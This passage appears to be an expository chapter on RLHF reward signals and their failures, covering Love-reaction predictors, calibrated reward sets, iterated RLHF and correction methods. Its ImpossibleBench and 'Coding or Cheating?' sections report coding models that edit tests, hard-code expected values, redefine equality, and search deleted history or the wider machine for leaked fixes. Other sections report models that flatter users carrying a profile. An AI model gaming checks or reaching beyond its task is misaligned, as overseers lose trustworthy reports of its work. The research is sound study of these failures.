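*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar signal at Meta, whose chatbot users can mark an answer with a heart, called a Love reaction. About one answer in 1,000 receives one. The training set for Meta's predictor contained 100,000 such answers, which would take about 100 million messages to collect at that rate. The reactions also cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so they provide little information about medical questions.

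The predictor was accurate on ordinary models. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on it, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the live rate of Love reactions. Han and colleagues then added it to training alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on predicted Love | Live Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
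|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The most heavily trained model began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every turn. Both trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. Hearts from live users rose as intended, so the predictor was reasonably accurate. The main problem was that a heart does not measure whether an answer helped. Repeated goodbyes in reply to gibberish may be an exception. Real users probably don't leave hearts on those, so the predictor may have extrapolated badly there. The helpfulness figures come from another reward model and have errors of their own.

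Even with a million prompts per version, the 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 19%. Rare harms are just as hard to detect. Suppose one user in 1,000 suffers a kidney problem after a careful answer about ibuprofen, and two in 1,000 after a careless one. A developer would need to follow about 23,500 people for each answer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

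They would also have to wait perhaps weeks for the outcome, even though training produces a new policy every few minutes. A kidney problem may have another cause, such as dehydration, or may follow a dozen conversations, only one of which mattered. A training algorithm that credits all the conversations equally is subject to the same noise as one that gives every word of an answer the same reward.

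Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because they predict whether someone still uses the chatbot a week or two later. A user whose share of Love reactions was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning, after adjustment for other early activity. But people who already like chatbots may both give more Love reactions and be more likely to return, regardless of the answers they get. Returning is also an incomplete goal, since someone whose problem has been solved may have no reason to come back. Meta's researchers caution that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict than reactions, so developers tend to distill reactions and hope that they track long-term use.

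### What passing a test proves

Fatigue and flattery do not affect a test that runs a program, but the test checks only some inputs. A program that returns 25 for every input would pass the earlier dose test, which checks only that an input of 10 returns 25. It would give half the correct dose for an input of 20, yet receive the same reward as the correct program.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often AI models write such programs. It altered the tests in two established coding benchmarks to contradict the tasks' written descriptions, for example by demanding 3 where the right answer was 2. The models were told to follow the description and leave the tests alone. A solution that follows the description must fail the altered tests, so every pass counts as cheating. In the version that changed a single expected value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks taken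 from real software projects but only 2.9% of the self-contained programming puzzles. When the tests contradicted each other, it passed 54% of the software tasks.

Some models edited the tests. Others recognized the test's input and returned the expected value, counted calls to a function so they could answer differently the second time, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

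These rates depend heavily on the situation. On contradictory versions of the puzzles, rewording the instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. The loosest wording told the model to pass all the tests, so some of that cheating may have been an attempt to follow conflicting instructions. On the contradictory software tasks, letting GPT-5 stop and flag the problem for a person cut its rate from 54% to 9%. Models that could resubmit after a failure cheated slightly more often on average (38% compared with 33%).

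A year later, *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) examined a different shortcut. Developers often build training tasks from public software by copying a project and reverting it to just before someone fixed a bug. If they do this carelessly, the real fix remains in the project's stored history, and a model can copy it and pass the tests. Gui removed the later history, blocked the network and gave recent coding models 20 tasks from three large projects. Nearly every model looked for the fix anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks and usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some searched the project's raw storage for deleted versions, and some went on to search the rest of the machine.

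Gui believes the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible, because such environments would have rewarded the habit, but Gui did not test it by training a model in one. The count may also include some honest work. The most severe category includes listing the installed software packages, which an engineer might also do in the two of the 20 tasks that concern installation and linking problems. But searching for deleted versions of the project is hard to explain that way.

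Both projects tested finished models, so they measure the tendency to game an evaluator but not how much a particular reward contributed to it. As in the reading experiment, gaming was most common where the policy couldn't find an honest solution, and this holds whether the evaluator is a person or a test.

### Reading code instead of running it

Tests also misjudge programs that weren't written to exploit them. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites studies that found incorrect programs passing tests, correct programs failing them, and a gap between what tests reward and what users want. Running tests is also slow, so some developers train a verifier that estimates whether a program is correct by reading it rather than running it. Such a verifier might quickly detect that a function returns 25 for every input.

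A learned verifier does not necessarily catch errors that the tests miss, though. OpenHands Critic, for example, was trained on the results of unit tests. If its training data counted programs like the one that always returns 25 as successes, it would have learned to rate them highly. A verifier distilled from tests inherits their blind spots and adds errors of its own. *Before the Rollout Ends* also reports that learned critics can become unreliable when the policy changes or runs inside different software. The policy changes continually during training, but a test still applies the same standard to every version.

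*SWE-RM* (2025) uses a verifier's scores as the reward for training coding agents, and argues that these scores are finer-grained than a pass or a fail and make training more efficient. Earlier work had mostly judged verifiers by how well they pick the best of several programs. *SWE-RM* finds that it also matters how accurately they separate right programs from wrong ones and how well *calibrated* their scores are, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the programs scored 0.8 are correct.

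A verifier can score the correct program highest and still reinforce wrong ones during training. Suppose it gives a correct program 0.9 and three wrong ones 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. Best-of-n sampling picks the correct program. But the average score is 0.65, so GRPO would make the correct program and two of the wrong ones more likely. A reliable test would give 1, 0, 0 and 0, so only the correct program would become more likely. If all four programs were wrong, the test would produce no update, while the verifier would push the policy toward whichever wrong program scored highest. Finer-grained scores help when that program is closer to a solution, but do harm when its errors are just harder to detect.

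Developers can also simulate the user. In the shopping experiment, a language model played the customer throughout training. The benefit of hindsight carried over to real people, but so did the harm of immediate feedback, which means the simulated customer shared a weakness with the people it replaced. Using a language model to imitate a tool, such as a database, would carry a risk that simulating a customer does not. A real database rejects a badly formed query, but an imitation might return a plausible result, and the policy would then learn to write queries that fail on a real database.

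### When the rule is easier to game than the preference score

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, released in May 2026, describes training image generators with learned preference scores and with rule-based rewards. With preference scores, the generator fell back on a few styles, colors and visual templates. Reward gaming was typically more severe with rule-based rewards and could begin very early. When trained on GenEval's object checks, the generator produced the right objects but simplified the background or left it out.

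The likely reason is that GenEval measures less of the picture. A preference model makes mistakes about backgrounds, but it was trained on people's choices between whole images, so an empty background usually lowers an image's score. GenEval doesn't score the background, so leaving it out has no penalty. In this case, the distilled judgment retains more of what people want than the exact rule does.

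The finding rests on inspection of sample images, without a measured rate of gaming. The two rewards may also have been optimized by different amounts. In one of the two generators, GenEval rose from 0.20 to 0.98, close to its maximum, while the preference score rose from 0.18 to 0.36, and these gains have no common scale. The line between rules and learned scorers is also not sharp, because the other rule-based reward in the experiments checks the writing in an image with text-recognition software, which is itself a trained network.

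As mentioned earlier, a KL penalty mainly affected when the gaming appeared. Combining rewards had a larger effect. When the generator was trained on GenEval, the preference score and a measure of agreement with the prompt together, it kept 93% of the GenEval improvement and 73% of the preference score improvement achieved by training on each separately, and its backgrounds were richer. With enough training, the shortcuts could still become dominant, so the developers recommend stopping early.

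### Separating the two losses

If a surrogate's score rises during training while the signal it was distilled from falls, the problem comes from distillation. If both rise but progress toward the goal still worsens, the signal was incomplete, and training on it directly would have risked the same result.

| Case | Signal behind the score | Goal | Main source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math graded by a small LLM judge | The exact answer check fell from 37.5% to 1.9% | Same as the signal | Distillation |
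| Programs trained on two simple tests | Human approval rose by 14.3 points | Correctness barely changed | Incomplete signal |
| Shopping advice with immediate feedback | Real customers gave good ratings | Average utility was negative | Incomplete signal |
| Love reactions | Live reactions rose by 28% | The helpfulness score fell by 16% | Mostly incomplete signal |
| GPT-4o update | Trial users seemed to like it | Honest, sensible advice suffered | Incomplete signal, perhaps with distillation error |

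Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to compression and argue that human, AI and rule-based rewards all share this flaw. The table supports the view that these rewards fail in the same way, but it shows that they fail to different degrees. In the math experiment, the exact check was by far the better reward, because it covers nearly everything that matters about a grade-school math problem.

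Distillation therefore causes most of the loss when a developer replaces a nearly complete signal with a weak imitation. For advice, conversation and the look of an image, the signals leave out much of the goal, and this omission causes most of the damage in the cases above. Nobody has measured both losses in one training run with human ratings, so we don't know how much each contributes in ordinary RLHF.

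## How much of the loss can be prevented or repaired?

Most repairs change the reward model but not the human feedback it is trained on, so each one can recover only some of the losses. For example, using several reward models instead of one can preserve disagreement between raters, but it does not correct a mistake that the raters share.

### Several rewards instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward with a small set of rewards, each with a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the rewards that prefer A equals the share of people who prefer A. The calibration error is the average over pairs of

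(weight of rewards that prefer A − share of people who prefer A)²

Each reward then trains its own policy. The method doesn't need to know who gave which label, but it does need several people's votes on each pair. It builds the set one reward at a time:

1. It trains a reward model on the vote shares instead of the majority's choice. If three of four annotators chose A, the target is 75%.
2. It computes what the set gets wrong. If the first reward prefers A, the set predicts 100% for A, and the remainder is −25 points.
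3. It trains another reward model to fit the remainders. On this pair, the negative remainder pushes the new model toward B.
4. It adds the new model and readjusts all the weights. If the new model prefers B, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 match the vote exactly.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until new models stop helping.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set of rewards is computationally intractable, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. But a small set can come close, because the number of rewards needed for a calibration error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε. On four datasets, two to four rewards built on a small Llama model had lower error than the best possible reward that always sides with the majority. The gains tapered off at about six rewards.

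That baseline is easy to beat. It counts only which answer a reward prefers, so it is 25 percentage points off when people split 75 to 25. A single Bradley-Terry reward could predict the same split by scoring the two answers 1.1 apart. The advantage of a set of rewards is that it can train different policies, but Halpern and colleagues did not train any. They used the rewards to rank sampled answers and found that the rankings differed.

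How much users gain depends on how the developer uses the policies. In the admissions example, 53% of choices favored essay tips over information about the grant, so a calibrated pair of rewards would have weights of 0.53 and 0.47. If the system picks one of the two policies at random for each request, the average value to users is 1.58, slightly less than before training. If each user gets the policy that suits them, the average is 3.20, compared with 2.00 for the best single answer for everyone. The distortion bounds apply only when all users get the same policy.

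Calibration also preserves errors. If 27% of raters pick the reassuring answer about ibuprofen because they don't know about the risk to the kidneys, the set gives 27% of its weight to rewards that prefer that answer. Halpern and colleagues suggest removing rewards that disagree with people unusually often, and prove a limit on how much this harms calibration, but the limit is loose. If a developer starts with a perfectly calibrated set and removes every reward that disagrees with people more than five times as often as the best possible reward does, the remaining set could still be off by 25 percentage points on a typical pair. The filter would also keep a reward that is wrong about ibuprofen but agrees with people about most other things.

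### A reward for each person

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for fitting models to individuals. On this view, training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist, while personalization would help people with minority tastes without making the models worse for the majority. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text, personalized models did 15% to 30% better than other models. The computing demands are manageable, since each person needs only a small set of added weights and one GPU can serve thousands of these sets.

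Gârbacea also warns that a model that knows someone well could manipulate them or show them only views they already hold. It could also cause *value lock-in*, in which people stop reconsidering their values because the model makes their current ones so comfortable. Gârbacea proposes *bounded personalization*, which lets style, length and technical level vary freely but requires safeguards on value-laden topics, such as control over one's own profile. Factual accuracy and safety information stay the same for everyone. For example, a chatbot could explain the risk to the kidneys in one sentence or five, but could not leave it out.

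Someone still has to set the bounds. People in the PRISM survey disagreed about guardrails, and much of their disagreement was about behavior for which Gârbacea would keep a single rule for everyone.

Flattery is the better-measured risk. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to tempt them into agreeing when they should have corrected or qualified what the user said. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, and a long conversation about math and science lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so the extra text alone does not explain the rise.

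The users were synthetic, and the models received the profile in the prompt. The models had not been trained on a personalized reward, and such training could make the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed three datasets of human preferences and found only a weak overall preference for agreeable answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. But the preference was stronger when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Pooling data from many users dilutes this stronger preference, whereas a reward fitted to one such user would probably learn it at full strength.

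*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement, but notes that a model can adapt to people without flattering them, for example by acknowledging someone's political views and then introducing others. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) raises the larger worry that personalized models could create an echo chamber around each user, but does not measure whether they do. Pooled training may also narrow opinion. Gârbacea cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

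### Rewriting the criteria

Methods such as ARGO can turn a reward model's hidden preferences into a written rubric that a developer can edit. Suppose the developer deletes the preference for accepting the user's premise and trains a policy with an LLM judge that applies the edited rubric. It is still an open question whether the policy would change as intended, and Sodhi and colleagues call for tests that also check for new failures. Replacing the reward model with the rubric also has effects beyond those of the deletion, because the rubric never captured everything the reward model rewarded.

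The closest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a language model write one rubric that emphasized each value and another that emphasized its opposite. They then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, one on each rubric:

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
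| Emphasizes the value | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Emphasizes the opposite | 36.9% |

The gap between the two kinds of rubric was in the same direction for all 20 values. It grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000.

The wording of a rubric therefore affects the policy, including wording that the developer did not intend. The instructions for writing the rubrics didn't mention flattery, but under the social harmony rubric the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gap went in both directions. They also swapped whole rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show what deleting a single line would do.

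*MetaRubric* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that anyone could predict a rubric's effect from its text. Its method revises the rubric during training as the policy's errors change. When the developers restarted training with the final rubric, they recovered only 5.0% of the method's improvement in one comparison and 20.7% in another. The same criteria can thus have very different effects depending on when training applies them.

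### Fresh labels for new answers

When a policy starts giving answers unlike the ones raters compared, developers can collect new comparisons of its current answers, retrain the reward model and continue training the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this with a small language model. In each round, the policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. A much larger reward model took the place of human raters, and its scores served as the true reward.

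After one round, hard optimization made the true reward negative once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. With the reward models from later rounds, the true reward stayed positive even at that distance. This held even when the reward model learned only from the latest 1,000 labels, so the freshness of the labels mattered as well as their number. Keeping the labels from every round worked best. The improvement leveled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design.

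The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice, though it discarded earlier progress. A policy that continued from the previous round did not recover once it had overoptimized.

Four rounds are also practical, because labelers don't have to interrupt training after every batch.

### When retraining feeds the error

Each round of fresh labels can replace one error with the opposite one, even if every label is right. In the earlier example, a reward model that can only learn a straight line learns from short answers that longer is better, and the policy's answers grow to 600 words, twice the ideal length. Raters then compare answers of 500 and 600 words and prefer the shorter ones. A reward model retrained on these new labels learns that shorter is better, and the answers shrink until they are too short.

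Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study this kind of feedback in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The policy determines which answers raters see next, and so affects the next reward model, but ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed. They define *alignment collapse* as a loop in which the policy exploits a blind spot in the reward model and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces the error. This could happen, for example, if a reward model with limited capacity adapts to the narrow range of answers the policy now gives and becomes less accurate about better ones.

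Let θ be the policy's weights, φ the reward model's weights, and φ* those weights after retraining on the policy's answers. If J is the average reward minus the KL penalty, the full effect of changing θ is

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. The second describes how the policy's answers change the reward model and how that changes the policy's own score. Gauthier and colleagues prove that including it amounts to adding a correction to each answer's reward. In a simplified version, where people give each answer a score U, the correction is

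−γ · (r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

Here ∇r is the gradient of the reward with respect to the reward model's weights, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. An overrated answer loses reward in advance because raters would mark it down in the next round, and an underrated answer gains reward because they would mark it up. For example, the authoritative wrong answer about ibuprofen has a proxy reward of 4 and a true reward of −2, while the careful answer has 2 on both. If γ‖∇r‖² is 0.5, the wrong answer's reward falls from 4 to 1 and the careful answer's stays at 2, so the careful answer now has the higher reward.

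The unsimplified correction is less reassuring because it favors any answer whose label would raise the policy's average reward after retraining, whether or not the increase is warranted. A policy with perfect foresight could therefore choose answers that train the reward model to give rewards that are too high. The simplified version mostly avoids this because it accounts only for an answer's effect on its own score.

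Developers don't know U, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a substitute that compares two successive versions of the reward model. If retraining lowered an answer's score, the method treats the answer as overrated. They tested both versions by training a 1-billion-parameter model for 500 steps, with another language model supplying the preferences. The table compares each version with standard retraining on 817 questions about common misconceptions, as judged by a third language model:

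| Correction | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the simulated raters' preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Based on changes in the reward model | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The stronger version has an unfair advantage because it uses the simulated raters to choose which answer to train on. A developer with that access could simply choose the answer the raters prefer. The realistic version has only a small lead, with a p-value of 0.029 in the researchers' one-sided test and about 0.06 in a two-sided test.

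Collapse also depends on the reward model. In small experiments by Gauthier and colleagues, collapse was especially likely when the reward model couldn't represent true quality, and a larger reward model made ordinary retraining work much better. In their language-model test, they trained only the reward model's final layer, which limits what it can learn. This helps reconcile the theory with the steady gains that Wolf and colleagues found. Wolf and colleagues' best design kept all the old labels and restarted the policy each round, which should weaken the feedback loop.

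### Several scorers and the lowest score

A developer can also train several reward models and use their disagreement as a warning, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes. Suppose three models score the wrong answer about ibuprofen 4, 4 and −1, and the careful answer 2, 2 and 1.5. The wrong answer still has the higher average, 2.33 to 1.83, but the careful answer wins, 1.5 to −1, if the developer uses each answer's lowest score.

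When Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds, averaging their scores gave no significant gain over using the latest model alone. But averaging and taking the lowest score both improved substantially with larger reward models, and by the fourth round both came close to the results of keeping all the labels. Combining the models this way requires running every reward model on every answer during policy training.

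Neither rule helps if all the models overrate the same answer, which is likely when they share a base model or learned from raters with the same misconception. Gradient regularization and early stopping also leave these errors in the reward model.

### People as the target, the surrogate as an aid

The repairs so far still use a surrogate's score as the goal. Statisticians can instead check a biased but easily obtained measurement against a small number of trusted ones and correct for the difference.

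Suppose a surrogate gives 10,000 of a policy's outputs an average score of 0.80. People score a random 200 of them and come out 0.12 lower than the surrogate on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in the differences. The corrected average is

0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68

The estimate from this method, called *prediction-powered estimation*, has a standard error of about 0.4/√200, or 0.03, because the surrogate's average over 10,000 outputs adds almost no uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.74. Without the human scores, the developer would have reported 0.80 with a tiny margin of error.

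It belongs to an older family of methods called *control variates*. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, use one to estimate how often people prefer one model's answers to another's:

estimate = human average − α · (surrogate's average on the labeled outputs − surrogate's average on all outputs)

If the surrogate scores the labeled outputs higher than the rest, people probably also rated them higher than they would have rated the rest, so the formula lowers the estimate. With α = 1, the formula gives the calculation above. With the best α, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and surrogate judgments. A constant bias doesn't reduce this saving, because a surrogate that is always 0.12 too high still has a correlation of 1 with human judgments.

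In practice, surrogates reduced the number of human labels needed only modestly, by at most 12.2% for an existing surrogate and 24.8% for one fine-tuned on human judgments of other models. These figures imply correlations of about 0.35 and 0.50 between surrogate and human judgments. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected LLM judge is more precise than human evaluation alone only under some conditions, and that the correction itself requires human labels.

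*Backpropagation through the Void* (2017) applies the idea to training. It uses the gradients of a surrogate c to reduce the noise in the score-function estimator without adding bias. In its basic form, the estimate is

(r(y) − c(y)) · ∇ log π(y) + ∇E[c]

In the earlier example with two equally likely words, the real reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. Suppose the surrogate scores them 0.9 and 0.2. The last term is then 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. Sampling A gives a gradient estimate of 0.225, and sampling B gives 0.275. Their average is the true gradient, 0.25, and the gap between them is a tenth of the gap between the plain method's estimates, 0.5 and 0. If the surrogate wrongly scored B above A, the average would still be 0.25, because the first term cancels the error.

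A developer can use a surrogate's slope without training the policy toward the surrogate's errors, but only if the real reward of every sampled output is known. If that reward is a person's judgment, someone has to judge every one of those outputs, which is the labeling the surrogate was supposed to replace.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, use human labels for only some of the data. The surrogate labels everything, and the method compares the gradients from human and surrogate labels on the examples that have both. Fully removing the surrogate's bias leaves a minimum amount of noise that depends on the number of human labels, and more surrogate labels can't reduce it. They therefore remove only part of the bias. When surrogate labels are plentiful, the best fraction to remove is

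a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias in the surrogate's gradient, n is the number of human labels, and S is the noise per human label that the surrogate can't explain. If B² equals S/n, the method removes half the bias. With four times as many human labels, it removes 80%.

In one test, a reward model learned from original preference labels on 1% of the data and surrogate labels, 20% of them wrong, on the rest. It predicted held-out preferences with 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for a method that removes all the bias and 64% for training on the original labels alone. The surrogate's errors in this test were random flips, which are easier to correct than a consistent bias toward long or confident answers.

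The method also did better in tests that used real reward models as surrogates, but one result is puzzling. With original labels on 5% of the data, accuracy rose from 66% to 71% using a surrogate that had a randomly initialized scoring layer and agreed with people only half the time. That surrogate contained almost no information about preferences, so part of the method's advantage probably comes from something else.

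Subtracting 0.12 from every score corrects the average but leaves the ranking unchanged, so a policy trained on the new scores would learn the same behavior. The average also doesn't show which outputs the surrogate overrates. If one output in 1,000 exploits a flaw, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no such outputs. Further training could make that exploit common and the bias much larger than 0.12, so the developer would need new human scores for the new policy.

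Frankel and colleagues' method updates its correction as the policy changes. But in their reinforcement learning experiment, the trusted scores came from an automatic check of math answers. For medical advice, people would have to rate some of the policy's new answers at every step.

The correction also carries over the raters' mistakes. If people score the reassuring answer about ibuprofen too highly, the corrected average accurately estimates their ratings, including that error.
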